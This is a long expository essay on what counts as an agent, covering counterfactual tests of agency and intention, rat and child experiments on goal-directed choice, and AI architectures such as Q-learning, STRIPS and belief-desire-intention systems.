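Kenton and colleagues ask whether the system would change its policy if its actions had different effects, rather than whether it would succeed. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it fails this test because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

Their example of something that passes is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so one time in four the mouse slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3. If the experimenter makes the floor so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese should learn to choose left. A mouse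 that merely liked turning right would keep choosing right.

The method can also help show what the mouse wants. If the mouse's position stops affecting whether it gets the cheese, and the mouse then no longer adjusts to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to something else. The experimenter has to make each change over many trials, because no agent can adapt to a change it has had no chance to discover.

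The thermostat wired to a cooling device fails this test, and so does the robot with a fixed habit. The Q-learning robot passes if it is still learning. If someone permanently blocks the long corridor, the robot's estimate for that corridor falls with each failed trip until it switches to the short one. It never predicts anything as it adapts. However, an experiment in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) illustrates that an observer can recover a causal model from the way a good policy adapts.

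The phrase "would change its policy" doesn't specify how much time the system has or who may help it. With a week and an engineer's help, a thermostat would change its policy too, which is why it counts as an agent together with its designers. A program can also pass the test without rewriting itself. The simulating robot can run the same code for years and still change corridors when someone corrects its map. The test depends on whether information about the change can affect the system's choice. A reader of Kenton and colleagues' own summary suggested calling such systems "consequentialists", because "agent" already means too many different things to people. That would be a better name for what the test detects.

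### What an agent is trying to bring about

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a related definition of which effects of an action an agent intended. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, someone might burn down his garage for the insurance money and destroy a neighbour's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get it anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have wanted to start the fire even if the car were sure to burn anyway.

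We can apply this to the robot that takes the long corridor because a crowd sometimes fills the short one. Suppose a porter promises to carry parcels through the crowd. The short corridor would then always work, making it at least as good as the long one. The robot therefore took the long corridor to get parcels through on crowded days. The long corridor also leads past the kitchen, but the short one would be no more reliable if it were guaranteed to do so too, so passing the kitchen was a side effect.

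The full definition uses the smallest set of situations that makes the alternative good enough. Oddly, this means the robot does not count as intentionally delivering the parcel on quiet days when both corridors are clear, because the parcel would have arrived either way. It does count if "stay in the post room" is one of the alternatives, because then the parcel would not have arrived. What the robot intends therefore depends partly on which alternatives one compares.

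Ward and colleagues give two versions of their definition of intention. In the subjective version, the causal model represents what the agent believes, so the counterfactuals are part of the agent's own view of the world. This version is needed for cases like that of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill him that way. In the behavioural version, the model represents the world as it is, and an observer uses counterfactuals about the agent, fixing an outcome and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds in the best possible way to every change and switches policy only when it gains by doing so. They acknowledge that the behavioural version covers "a very broad range of systems", many of which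 won't meet these conditions.

The thermostat is a borderline case. Its rule, "switch on below 20 degrees", stays the same when the sun keeps the room warm, and only the temperature reading changes. The formal definition compares rules, so by this definition the thermostat does not intend to warm the room. Someone who compared its behaviour would say that it does, because it stops switching on the heater when the sun warms the room instead.

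In practice, Ward and colleagues compare what systems do, for example in CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. An agent trained only on levels with the coin at the far right kept running right even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for what it did. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route, so it intended to get the coin.

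They also tested the language model GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model said yes but cautioned them about allergies. By the behavioural test, it had intended to get the user an ambulance. But the same test can give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that the model had intended to teach the user. It seems more likely that the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. The test works only if the tester can guarantee an outcome without changing anything else the system responds to, which is hard to do with words.

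### Is the goal only in the description?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise a measure of how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it is pursuing a given goal. If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so the measure cannot distinguish a mouse wandering at random from one searching for cheese. They accept that technical changes could deal with cases like this. Kenton and colleagues' test deals with this one by putting cheese in the maze.

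Their worry about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just food. Each experiment rules out some descriptions and leaves others. The delivery robot might be trying to get the parcel to room 12, or trying to trigger the sensor on the door of room 12. Those two descriptions imply different behavior once someone moves the sensor, so choosing between them is not just a matter of taste. If two descriptions would imply the same behavior in every situation, it is unclear what choosing between them would add.

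Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the networks' raw weights which task each had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is only weak evidence that goals can't be found inside a system, because Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their choice of classifier may explain the result, and because the networks only sorted data points, so on Butlin's account they had no goals.

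Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. To say whether something is an agent, one has to choose its boundary, the causal variables, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adapting. The thermostat, for example, adapts if any change in its output counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. The objection goes too far, because a train's speed also depends on what it is measured against, but once that is settled, the observer can't choose the speed.

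### Where the definitions predict different behaviour

People who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent do not expect it to do different things. The same is true of the robots, so one can list what each system does without settling what to call it:

| System | Has learned to take steps that pay off later | Changes course if its actions start to have different effects | Predicts and compares outcomes |
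|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No |
| Robot with a habit from past Q-learning | Yes | No | No |
| Robot that is still Q-learning | Yes | Yes, after enough failures | No |
| Robot that simulates its trips | Only if it learned to | Yes, once its map is corrected | Yes |

Butlin's minimal agency corresponds to the second column, Kenton and colleagues' definition to the third, and Davoody Beni's to the last. These are not just stricter and looser versions of one idea. If engineers wrote the simulating robot's map and program by hand, it would satisfy Davoody Beni's definition but apparently not Butlin's, because it never learned anything. Whether to reserve the word "agent" for one column is mostly a question of terminology.

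Davoody Beni's claim that counterfactual models are super-explanatory is about more than words. If it is right, the other marks of agency should depend on having such models. Yet the robot that is still Q-learning keeps trying, adapts to changes and takes unrewarded steps towards a later reward without predicting any outcomes. One could reply that these are not the marks that matter, but then the disagreement is about words again. Like the robot with the habit, this robot has nowhere to record a reported change, so if someone replaces the lock on room 12 and updates the building's map, it will keep fetching the key card until its estimates change.

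Adlam and colleagues claim that only a system that models consequences as it goes could cope with a complex world. This is also a prediction, and a system that coped without such modelling would refute it. Moruzzi's stricter requirement makes no difference in the example of the robot at the fork, because the robot only has to look ahead.

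## How much hypothetical reasoning do goal-directed animals and children have?

Hardly anyone doubts that a rat looking for food or a toddler reaching for a toy is pursuing a goal, so rats and toddlers are a better test of strict definitions of agency than thermostats are. If they can pursue goals without imagining alternatives, then agents in general don't need to imagine them. Rats can't report what they expect and two-year-olds can report only a little, so psychologists change something about the situation and see whether the behaviour changes.

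### Two tests of whether an action has a goal

A rat that presses a lever for food may be doing so to get the food, or it may be acting out of habit, like the robot that always turns right. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* (Alcaraz, Fresno and colleagues, 2018) sets out the usual criteria, under which an action is goal-directed only if it depends both on what it causes and on how much the animal currently wants the result.

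Contingency degradation tests whether the animal responds to the causal link between its action and the outcome. As Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013) explain in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food and then start giving it the same food whether or not it presses. The rat still wants the food, but pressing no longer affects whether it gets any, and the rat presses less.

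Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal responds to the current value of an outcome. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type for free. They then made some rats averse to the earned food and the others averse to the free food. When they returned the rats to the lever, which now delivered no food, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than those averse to the free food.

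Both groups had come to dislike a food, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. The rats also couldn't have learned at the lever that pressing now produced a food they disliked, because pressing produced nothing. They must already have stored some information about which food the lever produced, and this information combined with their new dislike. The Q-learning robot can't do this, because only further unrewarded trips would change its estimates.

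The experiment does not show that the rats compared several possible futures. Perhaps the lever simply made them think of the food, and the thought put them off. The link could also run the other way. Mannella and colleagues emphasise links that lead from a wanted outcome to the action that produces it, which they call inverse models. Wanting pellets would then bring the lever to mind, and a rat that had gone off pellets would have nothing to prompt it. That rat would pass the devaluation test without predicting what pressing would do. (Kenny's account of practical reasoning runs in the same direction.)

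Mannella and colleagues note that after extensive training in constant conditions, animals tend to keep performing an action even when they no longer value what it produces. *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) describes rats that had learned which of two levers to press when they received a particular signal. Some of them then learned, through illness, to avoid the pellets. When no pellets were available, these rats pressed the correct lever as much as rats that still liked the pellets. They pressed less only when the lever started delivering pellets again. An observer therefore can't tell whether a rat pressing a lever is acting for the food or from habit.

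### How far a rat's dislike reaches

Even rats that respond to devaluation may not work out its consequences in advance. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then received an injection that made them ill. In the next test, they pressed less only if they had tasted the sugar solution again between the injection and the test. Adams and Dickinson's rats had already had such a chance, because they ate the food several times while the aversion was forming.

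The psychologist Robert Rescorla found the opposite, that rats cut back on the action that had produced the sickening food even when they hadn't tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the number of steps between the action and the food explained the conflict. To get sugar, their rats had to learn to do two things in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Some of the rats then received an injection that made them ill straight after eating the sugar. The others received the same injection six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats that had fallen ill straight away performed the second action less than the others, but the first just as often. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after their illness cut back on the first action too.

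A rat that reasoned "pulling the chain lets me earn sugar, and sugar now makes me ill" should have lost interest in both actions at once. Balleine and colleagues think a simpler process governs the last step: the reward's appeal directly affects actions close to it. For earlier steps, the rat seems to discover how much it now dislikes the sugar only by tasting it. So it may have information about what pulling the chain leads to and still be unable to work out in advance how it will feel about the sugar.

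Alcaraz and colleagues found that rats' brains partly separate information about what an action does from information about what its outcome is worth. They used a drug to quieten either the neurons that run from the prefrontal cortex to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, or those that run the other way. Rats with quietened cortex-to-thalamus neurons stopped favouring the action whose reward they still wanted, but they could still tell which action had become pointless. Rats with quietened thalamus-to-cortex neurons could not tell which action had become pointless, and they had milder trouble with value, though the evidence for this milder trouble was statistically weak. Each experiment used only 14 rats, but the pattern resembles the division between the robot's probabilities and its utilities.

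None of these problems appeared while the rats were receiving rewards. During contingency training, the drugged rats cut back on the pointless action just as the others did. A rat that gets feedback can adjust as the Q-learning robot does, so only tests without rewards show whether it can also use what it has stored.

### Rats that pause at a fork

In 2007 Johnson and Redish reported brain activity in rats that looks more like the robot simulating its trips. When a rat reaches a fork in a maze, it often stops and turns its head from one path to the other, which psychologists call vicarious trial and error. Johnson and Redish recorded from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire mainly when the rat is in a particular spot. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012) explain in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* that while the rat paused at a high-stakes junction,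 cells for places further along the maze fired in sequence, first along one path and then along the other, although the rat had not moved down either.

If rats use these sweeps to evaluate routes, damage to the hippocampus should make them choose worse and perhaps pause less. Bett and colleagues tested this in a maze with two successive forks and four boxes, one of which held chocolate cereal. After a rat found the cereal, the experimenters left it in the same box for nine more trials, then moved it. The rat had to jump a 14-centimetre gap to reach a box, so a wrong choice wasted more effort. Six rats had lost an average of 60 percent of the cells in their hippocampus, and five had undergone a sham operation.

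The rats with hippocampal damage chose worse than the intact rats, both before and after they had found the cereal. But except in the first session, they paused and turned their heads about as often, so an intact hippocampus isn't needed for this behaviour. The intact rats did it more before they had found the cereal than afterwards, when they often ran straight to the right box. The damaged rats did not show this difference. The damage had no effect in a task where the rats only had to choose between a black and a white curtain.

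This is reasonable evidence that the hippocampus helps rats choose between places and adjusts their pausing to how much they know, but weaker evidence that they simulate each path and compare the results. Damage to the hippocampus could also have made the rats forget where the cereal was, in which case looking ahead would not have helped them. The rats also paused more on trials where they went wrong than on the trials just before and after, which suggests pausing is a sign of uncertainty at least as much as a way of resolving it.

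Place cells also fire in sequence at other times, in brief bursts known as replay. Ormond, Serka and Johansen (2023), in *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, checked whether these bursts help rats plan. Four rats had to choose one of three arms to get back to a food reward, and two of the arms delivered a mild shock. The researchers identified 98 replay events after introducing the shocks. Most happened at the main feeding place, where the rat waited for ten seconds between trips, and very few at the fork. The events did not favour the arm the rat was about to choose or the safe arm, and they ran backwards about as often as forwards.

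There were a few exceptions. One rat twice produced a sequence that ran up a shock arm just before it chose the safe one. Another rat twice produced a sequence up a shock arm followed by one up the safe arm. This could be deliberation, although doors left that rat only one way to go. Ormond and colleagues think replay in their maze mainly helped store the new information about the shocks, but they don't rule out that some events were plans. They also point out that the content of replay is hard to interpret, because other researchers have found replay both of routes that rats go on to take and of routes they avoid.

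Their result doesn't count directly against the sweeps at forks, because this kind of replay happens when a rat has stopped moving and its hippocampus has switched to a different pattern of activity. While the rat is running, a rhythm called theta dominates. Redshaw and Ganea (2022), in *Thinking about possibilities*, cite recordings in which cells represented both the left and right paths at a fork within that rhythm. They suggest calling such representations implicit, because the rat need not be aware of either path or understand that it can take only one. Even so, the rat has more than the robot with the habit, which has no representation of the corridor it does not take.

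### One simulation or several possibilities

A creature can simulate one way an event might go without realising that it might go another way. Developmental psychologists study this with a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. An experimenter drops a ball into the top, and it comes out of one of two exits at the bottom. A child who realises that the ball could come out of either exit should put a hand under each.

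In *Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare for certain and uncertain future outcomes*, Redshaw, Leamy and colleagues (2018) report that most four-year-olds in a 2016 experiment covered both exits of a forked tube from the first trial onwards. All the two-year-olds and many of the three-year-olds covered only one exit on the first trial. To check whether the younger children just had trouble using both hands, Redshaw and colleagues gave 32 children aged about two and a half both the forked tube and a second task, in which two balls fell down two separate tubes at once. Of the 16 who began with the forked tube, ten never covered both exits and only two did so every time. When these 16 children moved on to the separate tubes, 12 covered both exits every time.

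The children who began with the separate tubes did better on the forked one, but their success looked more like a carried-over habit than an insight. Nine of the 16 covered both exits of the forked tube at some point and then went back to covering one, while only one child did this with the separate tubes.

*Minimal representations of possibility at age 3* (Leahy, Huemer and colleagues, 2022) suggests a more specific explanation, which is that young children imagine the ball coming out of one exit and then treat this as a fact. To represent the exit as only a possibility, a child would have to mark it somehow, as adults do with the word "might".

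They tested this idea in three studies, each with 24 three-year-olds. An experimenter hid one coin in a lone chest and another in one of a pair of chests, so the lone chest was certain to hold a coin and each chest in the pair had a one in two chance. Children who treat a single simulation as fact will believe they know where both coins are, and should consider two chests equally good. But if an experimenter asks them to throw one chest away and keep the contents of the rest, they should do well, because the chest they believe is empty is always one of the pair.

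| What the children had to do | Wise choice | If they pick a side or coin at random | If they treat one simulation as fact | If they mark possibilities as possible | Estimated rate of wise choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one chest | The one standing alone | 50% | 50% | 100% | 62% |
| Throw one chest away and keep the rest | One of the pair | 50% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Throw one of the pair away, then pick from the two left | The one standing alone | 50% | 50% | 100% | 51% |

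Only the single-simulation account predicts that children will do much better at throwing away than at picking. One boy explained his choice by saying where each coin "went", although he could not have known which chest in the pair held one. The 62 percent is higher than the account predicts, but Leahy and colleagues show that a mixture of children would produce a similar figure. If 80 percent of three-year-olds treat one simulation as fact and 20 percent understand that there are several possibilities, the expected rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The spread of individual children's scores also fits this mixture.

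Treating one simulation as fact works better than guessing, but not as well as understanding the possibilities. Someone who picked a chest at random would find a coin two times in three. A child who treated one simulation as fact would see two equally good chests, the safe one and one of the pair. They would choose each half the time, and the one from the pair would hold a coin half the time, so they would find a coin three times in four. A child who understood the possibilities would always choose the safe chest and find a coin every time.

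How much an agent loses by treating a single simulation as fact depends on the problem. Suppose the robot at the fork simulated one trip down each corridor, treated both results as fact and tossed a coin if they were the same. It would choose the long corridor only 60 percent of the time and arrive on time with probability 0.72, compared with 0.70 for choosing at random and 0.80 for always taking the long corridor. To get most of the benefit of its simulator, the robot would have to simulate each corridor many times, treat each run as one way the trip might go, and count how often it arrived on time.

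Some researchers dispute that three-year-olds lack the idea of a mere possibility. Turan-Küçük and Kibbe (2024) point out that preparing for two outcomes requires representing the possible actions as well as the possible events, and they think three-year-olds struggle mainly with the actions. Some three-year-olds also pass a test in which they choose between a container that will certainly give them the toy they want and one that only might. This may be because the children control which container they use, but not where the ball comes out of the forked tube. If so, children may first understand the possibilities they control, which are the ones an agent needs to choose an action. Pupil measurements also suggest that 14-month-olds can keep two mutually exclusive possibilities in mind, although Redshaw and Ganea note that infants might do this without being able to reason about how the two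 are related.

### Do chimpanzees prepare for both outcomes?

Great apes in the 2016 experiment covered only one exit of the forked tube, much as two-year-olds do. In *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025) gave the task to 12 elephants, which could cover both exits by scooping with the trunk. One of them, a 16-year-old named Nammei, covered both exits in 89 of the 299 trials she did alone, while no other elephant did so in more than eight.

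But covering two holes at once may be unnatural for an ape. Lambert and Osvath (2018), in *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes*, questioned whether the task is a reliable test. When they dropped two rewards at once into two tubes, so the outcome was certain, the chimpanzees covered both exits on only 24 percent of trials, which supports their doubts. However, the figure fell to 3 percent when a single reward could come out of either tube, and the difficulty of covering two holes can't explain that drop.

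Engelmann and colleagues (2021) used a different method to argue that chimpanzees do reason about possibilities, and in 2023 they ran another experiment to avoid the problem with the hands. They put food on two platforms that would tip over if a stone fell on them, and taught chimpanzees to hold both platforms steady. An experimenter then dropped a stone through either a forked tube, which threatened both platforms, or a straight one, which threatened only one. The chimpanzees held both platforms on 72 percent of trials with the forked tube and 49 percent with the straight one.

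Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024), in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, don't think this shows that chimpanzees understand alternatives. The chimpanzees had no reason to hold the second platform with the straight tube, but they held both about half the time. On the first trial, eight of 16 chimpanzees held both platforms with the forked tube, and seven of 16 did with the straight one. A chimpanzee might also just want each piece of food, and notice both more when there is a tube above each. It would then protect both platforms without thinking that the stone would hit one or the other.

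In their reply, *Modal reasoning in non-human animals*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2024) accept that the extra tube might have drawn attention to the second platform. They argue that an earlier experiment of theirs did not have this problem, and that its chimpanzees would not have stopped searching after finding a reward in the first box if they had expected one in each. They also acknowledge that in their own work, chimpanzees choosing between a cup that must hold a reward and one that only might did not choose as they would have if they understood the difference. Leahy and colleagues cite a rate of 51 percent for chimpanzees on a task of this type, as expected if the chimpanzees treated a single simulation as fact.

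The 23-point difference in the platform experiment shows that the chimpanzees responded to the shape of the tube, but not that they saw the two outcomes as alternatives. The first-trial results make explanations based on attention or learning hard to dismiss. Engelmann and colleagues now propose that researchers on both sides design the next experiments together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean.

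### When children can change the past

Estimates of when children begin to reason counterfactually differ by several years, mainly because psychologists use the word "counterfactual" for two different abilities. Redshaw and Ganea explain that some researchers count any thinking in which a child imagines an alternative to reality. In one such study, children in Peru and the United States saw how a set of causes worked and then had to say what would happen if one part were different. Many three- and four-year-olds can do this. Other researchers count only thinking about how the present would be if something in the past had gone differently, and find that children start to do this at around four to six.

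The stricter definition matches Pearl's top rung, because the child has to keep some of what happened and change the rest. Easy questions may not require this. Suppose a dog with dirty paws has run across the kitchen, and someone asks whether the floor would be clean if the dog hadn't. A child could answer correctly by knowing that floors stay clean when no dogs run across them, without thinking about this floor or this dog.

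Byrne describes a harder test, in which a character changes her mind. Roy hears Betty say that she wants to write a letter to a friend, and goes out to the garden. While he is away, Betty's father tells her to do her homework. Roy comes back and sees her writing. The experimenters asked children why Betty would have been writing if her father had not spoken to her, and why Roy thinks she is writing. The answer to both questions is that she wanted to write to her friend. About a third of six-year-olds got both questions right, a third got both wrong, and most of the rest got only the counterfactual question right. Most eight-year-olds answered both correctly.

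These tests demand more than the ability to imagine an alternative. As Byrne points out, a child has to hold the real and the imagined situation in memory, stop the real one from taking over, and switch between them. The child must also understand a fairly complicated question. A four-year-old who fails might therefore have a simpler form of counterfactual thought that the test doesn't detect, and nobody can put the question about Betty to a rat. (Most adults bring both situations to mind within moments of hearing a counterfactual.)

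The late age is still a problem for anyone who thinks that agents must be able to reason about a changed past, because children pursue goals for years before they pass these tests. The two-and-a-half-year-olds at the forked tube put a hand under at least one exit on nearly every trial before the ball came out, so they were acting on an event that had not happened yet. Rats pass both tests of goal-directed action, and neither test requires them to suppose that the past had gone differently. If Moruzzi's requirement applies to every agent, its defenders have to either deny that these children and rats are agents or show that they have an ability that no current test has clearly detected in them.

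It is harder to find a goal-directed animal that doesn't predict outcomes at all, partly because of how psychologists define the term. An animal that stored nothing about what its actions produce would fail the devaluation test and would not count as goal-directed. Goal-directed animals therefore have information about outcomes by definition. Experiments can show what form that information takes, but the evidence so far is unsettled. A rat might think of pressing the lever and then predict the pellets, or wanting pellets might bring the lever to mind.

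A rat with only the second kind of link should not foresee the side effects of its actions. Suppose pressing a lever delivers pellets and also switches on a light, and the rat later learns, in another cage with no lever, that the light comes before a shock. Back at the lever, its desire for pellets would still bring the lever to mind, but it would not think of the light. A rat that predicted the results of pressing should hesitate before its first press after learning about the shock.

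## How do agent architectures represent alternatives, or do without them?

Psychologists can only infer what a rat stores about a lever it does not press, but researchers studying an artificial agent can read its program. Some of the goal-pursuing machines that engineers have designed since about 1970 don't represent rejected options at all. Others represent them as numbers, sentences or simulated trips, and some do so only during training.

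### Robots that respond without comparing

The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that act without representing alternatives. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes control systems made of many activities that run in parallel, each connected directly to the robot's sensors and motors. One activity might keep the robot from hitting things while another makes it wander. No central part gathers their information and chooses a plan. Robots of this kind moved around ordinary offices without supervision.

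*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) quotes Brooks's account of a robot called Allen, in which every sonar echo "represented a repulsive force". If the delivery robot worked like this, echoes from the trolleys in the short corridor would push it away, and it might well end up in the long one. But it would have no internal representation of how the trip down the short corridor would have gone.

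It is debatable whether these robots lack representations. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study that shares Brooks's title, quotes his later complaint that critics had misread him. The quotations show that he rejected explicit goals and AI's traditional ways of representing the world, but allowed partial models. Even so, an echo only carries information about a trolley that is there now, and to compare corridors the robot would need information about trips it has not made. The robot also has no explicit goal to edit, so if the dispatcher starts sending parcels to a different room, somebody has to rebuild part of it.

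### One number for each option

The Q-learning robot might store estimates of 0.8 for the long corridor and 0.6 for the short one. Unlike Allen, it has an entry for the corridor it rejects, which it consults on every trip. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that such estimates converge on the right values under certain conditions, including that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. But the entry is only a number and doesn't record where the corridor leads or what tends to block it, which matters when something changes.

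Suppose the dispatcher changes the destination. The long corridor now gets parcels there on time with probability 0.2, and the short one still does so with probability 0.6. A robot that plans with a map can look up the new room, simulate both trips and switch corridors before it sets out. The Q-learning robot has nowhere to enter the new room, so it keeps taking the long corridor. If its learning rate is 0.1, each trip closes a tenth of the gap between the stored value and the outcome. Single outcomes are 0 or 1, but using their average of 0.2 gives:

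| Trips since the change | Calculation | Value of the long corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.8 + 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.8) | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.74 + 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.74) | 0.686 |
| 3 | 0.686 + 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.686) | 0.637 |
| 4 | 0.637 + 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.637) | 0.594 |

The value after n trips is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ, which first drops below 0.6 at n = 4. Over those four trips, the robot makes 0.8 punctual deliveries on average, compared with 2.4 for the planner.

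A higher learning rate, such as 0.5, would help here because the value would fall to 0.5 after one average trip. But before the destination changed, a single failure, which happens on one trip in five, would have cut the value from 0.8 to 0.4 and made the robot leave the better corridor. If the destination changes back, the long corridor's entry stays at 0.594. The robot then has to explore, because if it always picks the higher number, it will never return to that corridor and discover that the entry is out of date.

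The planner has an advantage only if someone tells it about the change. If the recipient moves without notice, the planner also keeps taking the long corridor until failed deliveries lead it to correct its map.

Learned policies can also switch at once if they take the goal as an input. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes such a policy as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the history h of what the agent has observed and done, and the task g. If the robot has trained on deliveries to many rooms, a new room number can change its output from "long" to "short" without any search. A table of values could have a separate entry for each room too. So a robot that switches immediately when its destination changes need not be planning. (If training also varied how much each outcome was worth and supplied that as an input, such a policy could pass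 a version of the devaluation test that psychologists use on rats.)

One can tell the two designs apart by supplying information that the policy has no input for, such as a report that cleaners have closed the long corridor. The planner can use the report if its map can represent closures, but a policy that receives only a room number can't. This test is less useful for an agent that takes instructions in ordinary language, because its input can include almost any information. What a policy of this kind must contain if it succeeds across enough goals is a mathematical question.

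### Editing a description of the world

Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described a planning program for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. It represents a situation as a list of sentences in formal logic, such as "the robot is at a" and "box B is at b". For each action, the program has a precondition that must hold before the robot can act, a list of sentences to delete and a list of sentences to add. For example, pushing a box from m to n requires the robot and the box to be at m. To represent the result, the program deletes the sentences that place them at m and adds sentences that place them at n.

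To get a parcel from the post room to room 12, a delivery robot with this program would reason as follows:

1. It tries to prove "the parcel is in room 12" from the current list and fails.
2. It looks for an action that would let the proof continue, and finds "carry the parcel from the post room to room 12".
3. That action requires the robot to be in the post room. The robot is at the fork, so being in the post room becomes a new goal.
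4. "Go from the fork to the post room" achieves this goal, and the robot can do it now. The program edits the list to show the result, edits it again for the carrying, and proves the original goal from the final list.

Each edited list describes a situation that does not yet exist, and the program can consider further actions from there. Everything the change does not affect stays as it was, as in Pearl's method of replacing one equation.

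An earlier program by Cordell Green used theorem proving for the whole search. Logic alone does not imply that carrying one parcel leaves the others where they are, so a program that relies on proofs needs some way to establish everything that stays the same. Fikes and Nilsson report that this difficulty, known as the frame problem, kept Green's program from solving nontrivial problems. STRIPS avoids much of the frame problem by keeping each sentence on the list unless an action deletes it.

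The program cannot represent probabilities. A designer could state that both corridors lead to room 12, but the program would have no basis for choosing the one that works 80 percent of the time.

### Plans that keep alternatives out

Early planning programs were also designed on the assumption that the world would not change while they worked. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, point out that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely it is that something important has changed. Their remedy comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 theory that plans are commitments that shape later reasoning. Someone who plans to attend a meeting works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and assumes when planning the rest of her day that she will be there. Her plans can be partial, so she may decide to buy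 a book before deciding which shop to visit or which card to use.

In the design that Bratman and colleagues propose, one component uses a library of known recipes to generate ways to fill in existing plans, and another generates options when the surroundings change. A quick filter then discards options that conflict with what the agent already intends, so the agent weighs only those that remain. An override, which a fire alarm might trigger, lets certain options through despite the conflict. If the delivery robot intends to reach room 12 by noon, the filter can reject a long detour to the charging station without estimating what the detour would achieve.

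The design saves time by not considering most alternatives, but Bratman and colleagues acknowledge that the filter will sometimes reject an option the agent would have chosen after deliberating. A more sensitive override makes this less likely, but the agent then spends more time on deliberations that leave its plan unchanged.

Belief-desire-intention systems, which draw partly on this theory, keep separate records of what the agent believes, what it wants and what it has decided to do. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes one for managing air traffic that was then being tested at Sydney airport. Recalculating the landing sequence every time the wind changed could take too long, but never recalculating could leave aircraft following an outdated sequence.

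Rao and Georgeff distinguish three kinds of commitment. A blindly committed agent ignores any new belief or desire that conflicts with its intention. A single-minded agent will give up an intention because of new beliefs, and an open-minded agent because of new beliefs or desires. When the dispatcher changes the destination, the robot's goal changes but its beliefs about the building stay the same. Only an open-minded robot would turn round, while a single-minded one would carry on to the old room as long as it believed it could get there.

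The theory behind these systems represents alternatives in detail. Rao and Georgeff convert a decision tree into a set of possible worlds, one for each way chance might turn out. According to *Modeling Rational Agents within*, the branches inside each world are the options still open to the agent. The building with the crowd would have three worlds, one for each kind of day, each with a branch for each corridor. Working systems often represent alternatives in much less detail. Many search a library that programmers wrote in advance for a recipe that fits the current goal and circumstances, so the programmers have already done most of the hypothetical reasoning.

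*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, challenges Bratman's claims that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that an intention shifts the agent from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The abstract starts from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how likely each action is to lead to each state and simulates series of actions to estimate their worth. This explains a common experimental finding that in two-stage tasks, first choices depend both on how likely they are to lead to each second stage and on the rewards available there. If planning is such simulation, it is part of deliberation rather than a step that follows it. The simulations include both means and ends, so the agent selects them together.

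An example with two parcels shows the appeal of this argument. Suppose delivering parcel A is worth 1 and parcel B 1.2, and a robot has a 0.8 chance of delivering A but only a 0.5 chance of delivering B. If the robot chose its end by worth alone, it would pick B, with an expected value of 0.6. Parcel A has a higher expected value, 0.8, but the robot can discover this only by considering the means before it chooses an end.

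The argument does less damage to Bratman's main reason for having intentions. A robot that has simulated both deliveries and chosen A still saves time by not reconsidering at every door. The abstract also allows for bundling small movements into "options", such as getting a drink. In reinforcement learning, an option normally runs until it reaches its own stopping condition, so it works rather like a plan the agent has stopped reconsidering.

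### Imagining before acting, or only during training

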